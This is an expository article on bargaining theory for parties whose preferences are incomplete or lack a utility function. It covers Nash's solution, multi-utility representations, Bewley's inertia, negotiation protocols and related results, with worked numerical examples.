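# Compromise with agents that have no utility function or cannot rank every outcome

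## What bargaining theory assumes about the parties

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties who could all gain from an agreement settle on one of the many possible agreements. When a union and an employer negotiate a wage, or two states draft a trade treaty, each side prefers some deal to no deal, but they want different deals. The mathematical theory dates from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which shows how to select a single deal from a description of what two people want.

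Bargaining theory needs a very full description of what each party wants. Nash acknowledged that he was idealizing. He assumed that the two people were highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and "that each can accurately compare his desires for various things". Many people cannot do that, and a committee or a government may be even less able to. Some parties cannot compare certain outcomes at all. Others can rank the outcomes but have no view on how much better one is than another, or accept whatever is good enough, or want different things depending on the options available. How far the ideas of compromise, fairness and mutual benefit still apply to such parties depends on which assumptions each step of the theory uses.

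### From preferences to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one outcome to another as taking the first to be more desirable or choice-worthy. An agent is indifferent between two outcomes when it finds each at least as good as the other. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. On its own, the function gives only ordinal information, meaning the order in which the agent ranks the outcomes. If an agent ranks three holidays, from worst to best, as Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, their utilities could be 1, 2 and 3, or equally well 1, 2 and 900.

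Nash needed cardinal information, which ranks outcomes and also compares the sizes of the differences between them. He used the approach of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who, like the philosopher Frank Ramsey before them, derived this information from preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. In one such comparison, an agent chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. The probability of Cardiff rises until the agent is indifferent between the two options. If that happens at 75 percent, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If it happens at 5 percent, Bangkok is hardly better than Amsterdam.

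The method works only if the agent's preferences hang together in four ways, known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
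- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that mixes B with some third thing is at least as good as one that mixes A with the same thing in the same proportions.

An agent satisfies all four conditions exactly when some utility function describes it as an expected utility maximizer, meaning that it ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. The agent's preferences then determine the function except for its zero and unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state independence. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) credit Nash and the economist Jacob Marschak with stating it first, at about the same time, so Nash's bargaining paper is also an important early work in the theory of individual choice.

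All four axioms have critics, and completeness perhaps has the most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent should have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Defining "preference" as what the agent would pick guarantees completeness, because the agent has to pick something. But a preference then no longer shows what the agent judges better, which is what matters for a theory of mutual benefit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves acknowledged the doubt and mentioned a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" as the alternative, without developing it. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) built a theory without the assumption. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok 2002) later developed the vector idea into a multi-utility representation, which uses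 a set of utility functions instead of one.

People who would refuse every gamble that sets their life against ten dollars seem to violate continuity. The usual reply is that these same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. If an agent really does refuse to trade off some outcomes at any odds, a single ordinary number can't represent its utility. It needs something richer, such as an ordered list of numbers, and *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (2009) proves a theorem for such agents.

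The best-known problem for independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with 100 tickets in which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But if the 66 tickets that pay $2,400 under both options become blanks, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. Only the part common to both options has changed, so the switch violates independence, and no utility function over sums of money fits both choices. Some theorists reply that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a worse outcome than ordinary nothing, and that the description of the outcomes should include the regret. This reply preserves the axiom but makes it harder to say what would count against it.

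### Nash's problem and his answer

Besides the parties' preferences, Nash's model includes the set of feasible deals and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they make no deal. The feasible deals include lotteries over deals, since two people can always agree to toss a coin. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that a deal requires both parties' consent, while either party can bring about disagreement alone.

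Each deal then becomes a point on a graph, with one person's utility on each axis and disagreement at zero on both. Because the parties can mix any two deals by lottery, and because an expected utility maximizer values a mixture at the average of its parts, the feasible points form a convex set, one with no dents or holes. Nash looked for a rule that would choose one point from any such set. In Kıbrıs's presentation the rule has to meet four axioms, which concern the deal and should not be confused with the four about a single agent's preferences:

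- Pareto optimality: no Pareto improvement remains, that is, no change that at least one party prefers and no party disprefers.
- Symmetry: if the graph looks the same with the two people swapped, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: a new zero or unit for either person's utility does not alter the deal.
- Contraction independence: if some deals become unavailable but the agreed one does not, the agreed one stands.

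Only one rule satisfies all of these. The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' utility gains over the disagreement point:

(u₁(deal) − u₁(no deal)) × (u₂(deal) − u₂(no deal))

Contraction independence has drawn the most criticism. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with the condition that adding possible deals must never hurt a party if the other party's best possible result stays the same. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

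### Dividing 100 units

Suppose Ann and Ben can divide 100 units of some good and get nothing if they fail to agree. If Ann receives x units, her utility is x and Ben's is √(100 − x). Disagreement gives both zero utility, so the Nash solution maximizes the product of their utilities, x × √(100 − x). An even split gives a product of about 354, and 75 units for Ann give 375. The product peaks at about 385 when x = 2(100 − x), which leaves Ann with 66.7 units and Ben with 33.3.

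Running Nash's proof on these numbers shows where each assumption is used. Scale invariance permits dividing Ann's utility by 66.7 and Ben's by 5.77, which moves the winning deal to (1, 1). No feasible point then has coordinates that sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery giving it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1, and (1, 1) would not be the maximum. (This step needs both the lotteries and the expected utility form.) All the feasible points therefore fit inside a larger square that is symmetric between Ann and Ben and has one side along the line where the utilities sum to 2. In that larger problem, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1) as the solution. By contraction independence, (1, 1) is still the solution when the added deals are removed.

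If Ben's utility is instead 100 − x, he ranks the shares exactly as before, since he still prefers more to less. But the product is now x × (100 − x), which peaks at x = 50 and gives Ben nearly 17 more units than before.

Ben's attitude to gambles has changed. With the square root, he finds 25 units for certain as good as a coin toss between 100 units and nothing. With the straight line, he wants 50. If he were still more cautious, with a utility equal to the fourth root of his share, he would accept 6.25, and the Nash solution would give Ann 80. In general, if Ben's utility is his share raised to a power a between 0 and 1, Ann gets 100/(1 + a). If Ann's utility is curved in this way and Ben's is a straight line, Ben gets the larger share instead. So even if both always prefer more to less, the Nash solution can be any division in which both get something, depending on their utilities.

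The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is less sensitive here, giving Ann about 61.8 units when Ben's utility function is the square root and 50 when it is a straight line. Kıbrıs presents the same problem as a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, and reports that the pattern is general. Under either rule, a party does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

This gives both sides a reason to lie. In Kıbrıs's version of the game, each side declares its own utility function and the Nash formula sets the split. Declaring the straight line is at least as good as declaring the square root, whatever the other side does, so both declare it and split equally. Nash's model avoids the problem by assuming that each party fully knows the other's tastes. That seems a strong assumption to make about the one input that moved the answer from 50 to 66.7.

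De Clippel (2009) argues in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* that a von Neumann–Morgenstern preference is only a ranking, but one that covers lotteries as well as sure outcomes. On this view, the Nash solution doesn't need to measure strength of preference, and the two Bens simply rank some gambles differently. This is correct, and it makes the requirement more precise, since each party must rank every gamble over the deals as well as the deals themselves. De Clippel cites a 1969 result by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, which shows that no rule based only on the parties' utilities can be efficient, leave both parties better off than disagreement, and be unaffected by changes to the utility functions that preserve how each party ranks the deals. An ordinal solution, which uses only those rankings, must therefore give up efficiency or mutual gain, or use other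 facts.

The theory also leaves out much information about the bargaining problem. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), in *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, take two risk-neutral people bargaining over a prize worth 1 euro to one of them and some other sum to the other. The Nash solution divides the prize in the same way whether that other sum is 1 euro or 1,000. This follows from scale invariance, which is a reasonable assumption because nothing in the axioms makes one person's utility comparable with another's. Still, most people asked to arbitrate would want to know about the 1,000 euros. De Clippel raises a similar objection using five problems, some about sharing money and one about sharing four apples and four bananas. The problems differ in almost every practical respect, but Nash's framework has to treat them as one because they produce the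 same graph. De Clippel therefore restates the axioms in terms of outcomes and preferences, and adds that preferences over unavailable outcomes must not affect the deal. The restated axioms still lead to the Nash solution, but they also still require the parties to have complete preferences over lotteries.

### What each party has to supply

Nash's own example shows how much information is involved. Bill and Jack can barter nine small objects, among them a book, a ball, a pen and a knife, and Nash assigns each object a utility for each man, eighteen numbers in all. In the solution, Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, a product of 56. The ball goes to Jack because of a fairly small difference between two products. Knowing only that each man wants the ball would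 not settle who should get it. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), a sequel that extends the theory to threats, Nash states that the information about the two people's attitudes "must be expressed quantitatively".

Behind the numbers stand five things that a party must be able to provide, and a real party can fall short on any of them:

- A comparison of each deal with no deal. Someone offered a better-paid job in a distant city may be unable to say whether it beats staying put.
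- A comparison between deals. A health ministry may find no common scale for a treaty that saves lives and one that relieves pain, and a satisficing party, which accepts the first offer that is good enough, never makes the comparison.
- A measure of strength. A negotiator may know that she prefers 60 units to 50 and have no settled view about any gamble between 40 and 70.
- Choices that do not shift with the menu. A car buyer may care mostly about speed when looking at one pair of cars and mostly about safety once a third is on the lot.
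- A single set of preferences. A coalition may contain members with different aims, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok note that it may then take one utility function per member to describe what the coalition wants.

Some of these failures are more serious than others. If Ben could rank the shares but had no attitude to gambles, he and Ann could still rule out any agreement that wasted part of the 100 units, but they would have no formula for choosing among the remaining divisions. The problem is more basic if Ben cannot compare a deal with the disagreement point. Suppose his share came with a duty to work alongside Ann for a year, and he could not say whether 30 units on those terms were better or worse than walking away. Even if he could rank 30 units above 20 and below 40, his gain in Nash's product would be undefined, and nobody could say whether the deal was a Pareto improvement on having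 no deal.

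## When a deal counts as an improvement for a party that cannot rank every outcome

Suppose Ben cannot say whether a deal that gives him 30 units and a year of working with Ann is better than walking away. He may be indifferent between the two, or they may be incomparable for him, meaning that he neither prefers one nor is indifferent. A slightly better offer can distinguish these cases. If Ben is indifferent, he would take 31 units on the same terms, since any improvement breaks a tie. If he still cannot say whether 31 units is better than walking away, then the original deal and walking away are incomparable for him.

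The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates the small-improvement test with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinetist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the two careers don't seem equally good either.

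The test relies on transitivity, and Raleigh objects in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* that someone who trusted completeness more than transitivity could give up transitivity instead. This is logically right, but bargaining theory has its own reason to keep transitivity. In any finite list of deals, a party that cannot rank some pairs of deals can still find at least one to which it prefers no other, as long as its preferences don't run in a circle. If they do, it may find none.

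Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the test cannot separate incomparability from vagueness in words like "better than". Flanigan and Halstead, in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability* (2018), consider the view that vague words have sharp boundaries which nobody can locate. If that view is correct, the two careers are comparable, but the person doesn't know how they compare. This matters for the theory of value, but it hardly helps Ben, who still has no ranking to act on.

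### From one utility function to a set of them

Aumann's 1962 theory gives an agent with incomplete preferences a single utility function that respects every preference the agent does have. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred one has the higher expected utility. The reverse does not hold. Suppose the person choosing a career weighs things in two ways:

| | Law | Slightly better law | Music |
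| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money counts heavily | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Art counts heavily | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Average | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

The better legal career beats the ordinary one on both weighings, while music wins on one and loses on the other. The average of the two weighings also puts the better legal career above the ordinary one, which is the person's only real preference, so it is a function of Aumann's kind. But it ranks the better legal career above music too, which the person does not. *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences* (Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho, 2025) credits the economists Mukul Majumdar and Amartya Sen with the general point that one such function is not enough to recover the original preferences. Each function is a completion, a full ranking that fills in the gaps.

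The remedy is to keep both rows of the table. In the theorem they published in 2004, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed that a suitable set of functions always exists if the preferences meet the standard axioms other than completeness. For transitive preferences that satisfy independence and continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q:

p is at least as good as q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every u in U

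The agent strictly prefers p to q if every function in the set ranks p at least as high as q and at least one ranks it higher. If one function ranks p higher and another ranks q higher, the lotteries are incomparable. The theorem covers prizes that form a compact metric space, such as any finite list of deals or all sums of money from 0 to 100. Continuity here means that a ranking that holds all along a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at the limit. The set is unique only in a limited sense, because adding the average of two functions already in it changes no preference. If the set contains only one function, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer.

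*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* proves that a weaker form of continuity is enough when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many. The weaker form is therefore enough for a negotiation over a finite list of deals.

Bewley had already applied the same unanimity idea to beliefs in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), which first circulated in 1986. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley's agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions. It prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

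A farmer puts the chance of a dry summer anywhere from 20 to 40 percent and cares only about expected money. She prefers buying a ticket that pays a dollar in a dry summer only if it costs less than 20 cents, and she prefers selling one only for more than 40 cents. At prices in between, she has no preference between trading and not trading. If her neighbour's range is 30 to 50 percent, no price makes both of them prefer betting to not betting. Two expected utility maximizers with estimates of 30 and 40 percent would bet.

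Preferences with gaps don't determine what an agent does, so Bewley added an assumption of inertia, which is that the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. Bewley says rationality permits inertia but does not require it. The assumption also makes the theory testable. If every choice counted as a preference, no options would count as incomparable, because a person holding one option either will or will not take a small bribe to switch. Under inertia, a person holding either of two incomparable options may refuse to swap it for the other even with a small bribe added, whereas a person who was indifferent between them would accept.

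### Where the gaps come from

A set of weighings can describe parties with quite different problems, including a conflict of values. Learning more about the two treaties may not settle the health ministry's conflict between saving lives and relieving pain. But outcomes can be comparable even without a common scale. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes incommensurable items as those that "lack a common measure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives James Griffin's example of trumping, in which any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. A ministry that always put lives first would have no ordinary exchange rate between lives and pain relief, but it could still rank the treaties.

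Gaps in a party's preferences can also come from unresolved beliefs. Bewley's agent can rank any two gambles whose odds are known, but may be unable to rank them when the odds are unknown. If anything can close these gaps, it is evidence about the world. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) allows for gaps in both beliefs and values, which it represents with a set of probabilities paired with utility functions. Karni and Vierø (2021) measure separately how incomplete a party's beliefs and tastes are, and propose ways to elicit both measures that give the party a reason to answer truthfully.

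Nau also mentions cases where only partial information about the decision maker is available. A mediator who has asked a client five questions may be left with a range of possible utility functions even if the client has just one. The range then reflects what the mediator hasn't yet learned about the client, and a sixth question may be enough to identify the right function.

Finally, the party may be a group. Each partner in a firm may rank every deal, but if the firm prefers one deal to another only when all the partners do, its ranking will have gaps wherever they disagree. More evidence may not close these gaps, because the partners could agree on every fact and still want different things.

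### Two rules for accepting a deal

Suppose A can sell a dataset to B, who values it at 20. A would lose some privacy and some future business by selling, and that loss amounts to anywhere from 10 to 30, depending on how A weighs it. How should A respond to a proposed price?

The cautious rule applies Bewley's inertia to bargaining, so A leaves the status quo only for something better on every weighing. The permissive rule lets A accept any deal on which it at least breaks even on one or more weighings. At a given price, A's gain is the price minus its loss, and B's gain is 20 minus the price.

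| Price | A's gain | B's gain | Cautious A | Permissive A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −22 to −2 | 12 | refuses | refuses |
| 15 | −15 to 5 | 5 | refuses | accepts |
| 20 | −10 to 10 | 0 | refuses | accepts |
| 32 | 2 to 22 | −12 | accepts | accepts |

If A is cautious, it needs more than 30, but B will pay no more than 20, so no trade occurs. Under the permissive rule, any price from 10 to 20 can be acceptable, though choosing among those prices is a further problem. If A's loss were known to be 15, both rules would allow a price from 15 to 20.

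Both rules look bad at their extremes. A permissive A might sell for 10, which leaves it 20 worse off on its least favourable weighing and exactly even on its most favourable. A cautious A would refuse 29 from a richer buyer as firmly as it refused 11. That seems too blunt if, as Hájek and Rabinowicz propose, incommensurability comes in degrees and people often lean one way with some hesitation. A could instead accept when more than a certain share of its weighings favour the sale. But a range from 10 to 30 gives no reason to count every figure in it equally, so A would have to decide how much each figure counts, which it has so far been unable to do.

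Which rule is sensible depends partly on why A has a range. If A hasn't checked its contracts, it should check them before using either rule. If A is a firm whose partners disagree about the loss, the cautious rule gives every partner a veto, while the permissive rule allows a sale that only one partner supports. If the range reflects a conflict of values, later events may never show which figure was right, and A may reasonably treat keeping the status quo as safer. But A's inability to compare the outcomes does not by itself justify treating the status quo as safer.

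### What happens to mutual benefit and efficiency

A deal is individually rational if each party does at least as well as at the disagreement point. For A, this can mean doing at least as well on every weighing or on at least one. Under the first reading, no price that B would pay is individually rational. Under the second, every price from 10 to 20 is.

"Mutual benefit" is ambiguous in the same way. At a price of 15, B gains 5, but we can say only that the deal is not clearly bad for A. A may have consented freely, but consent under the permissive rule isn't evidence of a gain. It seems better to reserve the phrase for deals in which each party gains on every weighing, even though fewer deals will qualify.

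The Pareto improvement needs more repair because of its condition that no party disprefers the change. With complete preferences, a party that doesn't disprefer a change finds it at least as good. With incomplete preferences, A can fail to disprefer a sale merely because it cannot compare the sale with keeping the data. Suppose A sells the data to B for 19. B prefers this to no sale and A has no preference, so the sale is a Pareto improvement. B then offers to return the data, unused, for 21. B prefers this to keeping the data because it ends up 2 ahead instead of 1. The data is worth between 10 and 30 to A, so A again has no preference. After two Pareto improvements, A has the data back but is 2 poorer, which is a small money pump.

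*Réduire l'arbitraire par la négociation quitte à concéder* (Delecroix, Morge and Routier, 2014) uses a stricter definition, under which a change is an improvement only if every party finds the new outcome at least as good as the old one and at least one party prefers it. This excludes any change where some party cannot compare the new outcome with the old one. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available change is an improvement in this sense.

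Efficiency is now a weaker guide for the parties. Not trading is efficient, because no price leaves both A and B at least as well off on every weighing. But a sale at 15 is also efficient, because undoing it on terms B would accept would leave A worse off on some of its weighings. If the loss were known to be 15, by contrast, not trading would be inefficient. Bewley finds the same in insurance, where two traders with identical preferences and very unequal exposure to a risk may not trade at all, and the result can still be Pareto optimal. So an outsider who sees no trade cannot conclude that the parties have missed a gain.

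Cautious parties tend to stay with the status quo because they accept a move only if every weighing favors it, so additional weighings can only rule moves out. If A's range narrowed to 10–18, prices just above 18 would work. If A's range stayed at 10–30 and B's value also became a range, say 15 to 25, a cautious B would buy only below 15, and the gap between the two sides would grow. A cautious A sells only above 30, but if B already held the data, A would pay less than 10 to get them back. Whether A ends up with the data may therefore depend on who held them at the start, even if A's preferences are the same.

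The cautious rule can also help a party that cannot rank every outcome. If B valued the data at 40, trade would be possible under either rule, but the price range would be 10 to 40 under the permissive rule and 30 to 40 under the cautious one. The cautious rule would exclude prices between 10 and 30 because A cannot rank them against no sale. This gives a party a reason to exaggerate its doubts, just as parties in Nash's model have a reason to misreport their attitude to risk.

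A cautious party can most easily defend keeping its current plan when an offer comes as a surprise. If it could have foreseen the offer, it may have passed up a better plan. Bewley describes a person who will earn either 3 or 5 next period and puts the chance of earning 3 between 1/6 and 1/3. Planning without insurance, she borrows 2 now. Someone then offers her insurance that pays two units if she earns 3 for each unit she gives up if she earns 5. She declines because buying it is worthwhile at a chance of 1/3 but not at 1/6. Had she allowed for even a small chance of the offer, she could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy a little insurance if it came, which would have been better than her original plan at every probability in her range.

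### A negotiation protocol for partial preferences

The rules so far decide whether one party accepts one offer. Delecroix, Morge and colleagues (2016) designed a negotiation among several parties who have rankings with ties and gaps instead of utility functions. They proved that it always succeeds and that it reaches fair agreements when the parties cooperate. Delecroix (2015), in *Dialoguer pour décider*, a doctoral thesis in computer science, sets out the rules:

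- In each round, all the parties simultaneously propose one or more options.
- A party may not repeat its own earlier proposals, and may propose nothing only when it has run out of options.
- The negotiation closes as soon as every party has proposed some common option.
- If there are several such options, the parties compare the latest round in which anyone proposed each one, and keep the earliest. They break ties by the next-latest round, and so on.

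The parties are guaranteed to agree within as many rounds as there are options. Each party has to name at least one new option per round, so by then every party has named every option.

Delecroix defines fairness using ranks. A party gives rank 1 to every option if it prefers no other option to it. It then sets those options aside, applies the same test to the rest to find its rank-2 options, and continues. A higher rank number counts as a larger sacrifice, and an option is fair if it makes the largest sacrifice by any party as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. A cooperative party proposes all its rank-1 options in round 1, all its rank-2 options in round 2, and so on. If every party does this, the protocol finds exactly the fair options.

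In Delecroix's example, three cooperative parties choose among six options, a to f:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party 1 | a, b, c | d, e | f |
| Party 2 | c | d | e, f |
| Party 3 | a, b | e, f | d |

After three rounds, all three parties have proposed d, e and f. Two parties proposed d in round 2 and the other in round 3, and the same is true of e. Two parties didn't propose f until round 3, so f drops out and the parties can draw lots between d and e. Options a, b and c have a better average rank, but each is some party's fourth choice.

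Now suppose party 3 stalls by proposing only one of its tied or incomparable options per round. It names a, then b, then either e or f, and whichever it names last becomes the only agreement. This rules out d, which party 3 ranks below both e and f, but the agreement may now be f even though e is Pareto-better. Delecroix proves that when the others cooperate, a party never prefers the agreement it gets by cooperating to the one it gets by stalling. With a strict and complete ranking, the two strategies are the same because there is only one option to name next.

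It is less clear how often this would matter. In simulations of a two-party version with ten options, Delecroix and colleagues found that stalling produced a better result in at most about 15 percent of runs against a cooperative opponent, and at most about 30 percent against another staller. The preferences were generated at random, so these figures are weak evidence about any particular negotiation. More encouragingly, two parties usually ended with fewer acceptable options than one party choosing alone, because one party's preferences could decide between options that the other could not rank.

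The 2016 article illustrates the protocol with paratroopers who land in an unknown maze and must agree where to meet. It is natural to assume that they cooperate, since they all want to meet as soon as possible. A seller and a buyer have less reason to reveal their rankings in good faith.

The protocol also has no disagreement point. Adding "no sale" to the list of options doesn't fully solve this. In the data example, suppose the options are no sale and prices of 12, 15 and 18. A cannot compare no sale with any of these prices, so it proposes both 18 and no sale in round 1, and 15 in round 2. B proposes 12 and then 15. They agree on 15, although A never judged 15 better than keeping its data. To avoid this, A would have had to propose none of the prices, which the rules forbid.

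The result also depends on which prices are on the list. When 19 is added, A reaches 18 in round 2 and 15 in round 3, while B reaches them in the opposite order. The protocol then gives a tie between 15 and 18, even though neither party's view of those two prices has changed. Delecroix accepts this dependence as a consequence of measuring sacrifice by rank.

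## Choosing one deal when several cannot be ranked

In the data sale, A's loss is anywhere from 10 to 30 and B values the data at 20, so a permissive A could accept any price from 10 to 20 or keep the data. The Nash solution can't pick one of these because it requires a single figure for A's loss. A mediator could compute the solution for every figure in the range and collect the results, or could pick a deal at random.

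### Solving every completion

Suppose A's loss is c and both sides care only about expected money. At price p, their gains of p − c and 20 − p add up to 20 − c whatever the price, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The Nash price is therefore:

p = (c + 20)/2

| A's loss | Nash price | Gain to each side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 14 | 17 | 3 |
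| 18 | 19 | 1 |
| above 20 | no trade | 0 |

Over A's whole range, the answers are the prices from 15 to 20, plus no trade. This excludes some prices that a permissive A would accept. At 12, for instance, A might gain 2, but B would gain 8, and 12 is not an equal split for any figure in A's range.

Every deal in the set is efficient. If some change were at least as good for both parties and better for one, it would still be an improvement after filling the gaps in A's preferences, so the original deal could not have been the Nash solution. But these deals don't guarantee mutual gain, because A's real loss may be higher than the price.

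Each price below 20 matches exactly one figure for A's loss, so choosing 17 amounts to deciding that the loss is 14, which is the judgement A couldn't make. Better information helps. If A checks its contracts and narrows the range to 12–18, the prices run from 16 to 19 and not trading is no longer a candidate outcome. Gaps on B's side widen the range of prices. If B's value is anywhere from 15 to 25 and A's range is still 10–30, the prices run from 12.5 to 25.

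Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, proves a general result of this kind for strategic games. A Nash equilibrium, which is different from the Nash solution, is a combination of strategies in which no player would prefer to switch, given what the others are doing. Bade shows that the equilibria of a game with incomplete preferences are the union of the equilibria of its completions. A completion fills in the missing rankings and keeps every preference a player already has, so if nobody wants to switch under the completion, nobody wanted to switch before. Conversely, if no player prefers to switch in the original game, we can fill the gaps in favour of staying, and the same strategies are then an equilibrium of that completion.

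There are many completions, so Bade also gives a simpler procedure, which is to describe each player by a list of scores and try different weighted sums of them. This also requires the preferences to have a concave vector representation. Roughly, a blend of two strategies must score at least as well on every criterion as the average of their scores.

Without concavity, maximizing a weighted sum can rule out a reasonable choice. Suppose a firm cares about profits and sales, as in Bade's applications, and its three options give profits and sales of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). No option is better than another on both counts, so the firm could reasonably choose (4, 4). But if the weights add up to 1, the weighted score of (4, 4) is always 4, while at least one of the other options scores 5 or more. The firm would therefore never choose (4, 4) by maximizing a weighted sum, but it would with a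 different completion, such as profits multiplied by sales.

The main drawback is the large number of equilibria. According to a review of Bade's article, Bade acknowledges this and hints that the usual ways of narrowing them down are not very promising here. In *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*, Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015) make the more basic objection that a player has no clear reason to stick to its equilibrium strategy if it can't compare that strategy with some alternative. They study a weaker standard, which rules out a strategy only if the player could choose a better one whatever it thinks the others might do. They prove that adding preferences never enlarges the set of remaining strategies.

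Gerasimou (2018), in *Dominance-solvable multicriteria games with incomplete preferences*, gives a way to reduce the number of equilibria in some games. The method repeatedly deletes any strategy for which another strategy does at least as well on every criterion against everything the opponent might do, and sometimes does better. In Gerasimou's example, this reduces two equilibria to one, but the remaining equilibrium is worse for both players. Each player scores 2 on each of their two criteria there, whereas in the deleted equilibrium the row player scores 4 on both and the column player scores 5 on both.

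### When the arbitrator cannot rank the deals

Sometimes each party has a utility for every deal and the gaps are in the arbitrator's ranking. For example, an arbitrator may be unable to compare a fairly equal deal with an unequal one that has a higher total. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, study rules that can choose several deals at once. For such rules, Nash's contraction independence becomes an axiom due to the economist Kenneth Arrow, which has two halves:

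- The Chernoff axiom: if the rule chooses a deal from a large set, it also chooses that deal from any smaller set that contains it.
- The dual Chernoff axiom: if new deals become available and the rule still chooses one of its earlier choices, it still chooses all of them.

Most critics of Nash's axiom object to its Chernoff half, but Nakada and Nakamura object to the other half, the dual Chernoff axiom. Suppose an arbitrator chooses both an equal deal and an unequal one because it can't compare them. A new deal then becomes available that gives everyone more than the equal deal but has a lower total than the unequal one. The arbitrator should presumably drop the old equal deal and choose the other two. The dual Chernoff axiom forbids this, because it requires the arbitrator to keep choosing the old equal deal as long as it still chooses the unequal one.

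Nakada and Nakamura replace that half with two weaker conditions. If the rule chooses the same deal from each of two sets, it must also choose that deal from the two sets combined. And if new deals become available but the rule chooses none of them, it must keep all its earlier choices.

The coarse Nash solutions are exactly those that satisfy these conditions together with the Chernoff axiom, efficiency, scale invariance and continuity. Each has a test for whether one deal beats another, and chooses every deal that no available deal beats. The test uses the change in the logarithm of each party's gain, so it depends on proportional changes. It must count a change as an improvement if everyone's gain increases, must not do so if nobody's gain increases, and must count two improvements in a row as an improvement. Under the most decisive tests, one deal beats another if the product of the gains,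 possibly with weights, is higher, while the least decisive test requires everyone to gain more.

One of the paper's examples uses a range of weights. Ann and Ben are dividing 100 units again, and both have straight-line utilities. If Ann's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the weighted product is

(Ann's share)^w × (Ben's share)^(1 − w)

which peaks when Ann gets 100w units. Suppose the arbitrator thinks Ann's weight should be somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and counts a change as an improvement only if every weight in that range favours it. The solution is then every efficient division that gives Ann 40 to 60 units. If one favourable weight were enough, two improvements in a row could leave everybody worse off, much as selling the data and buying them back left A poorer.

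In another example, one deal beats another if everyone gains more or if the product of the gains is higher by more than a threshold. Nakada and Nakamura describe the threshold as a difference between products, but their definition uses logarithms, which makes it a ratio. With a threshold of 10 percent, the deals that no other deal beats give Ann anything from about 35 to 65 units. If the test treats the parties alike, these unbeaten deals always include the ordinary Nash solution.

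This doesn't work for the data sale, because Nakada and Nakamura assume that every deal gives each party a definite positive gain over no deal, and A has no definite gain. The coarse solutions are more useful for a mediator who knows what the parties want but can't decide how much each party's gain should count.

### Adding up preferences that have gaps

An arbitrator might instead want to combine the parties' preferences into a single ranking for the whole group. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities if the individuals and the group all maximize expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. If the group also finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every individual does, the weights can't be negative.

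Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, extend this to parties with sets of utility functions. Under the stronger condition, and a technical one about the sets, each utility function in the group's set has the form:

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + constant

Each u comes from one individual's utility set, and no θ is negative. The technical condition, closedness, holds for some choice of utility sets whenever finitely many functions are enough to describe each party. If the group only has to be indifferent when every individual is, the sum can contain two functions from the same individual's set, one weighted positively and the other negatively.

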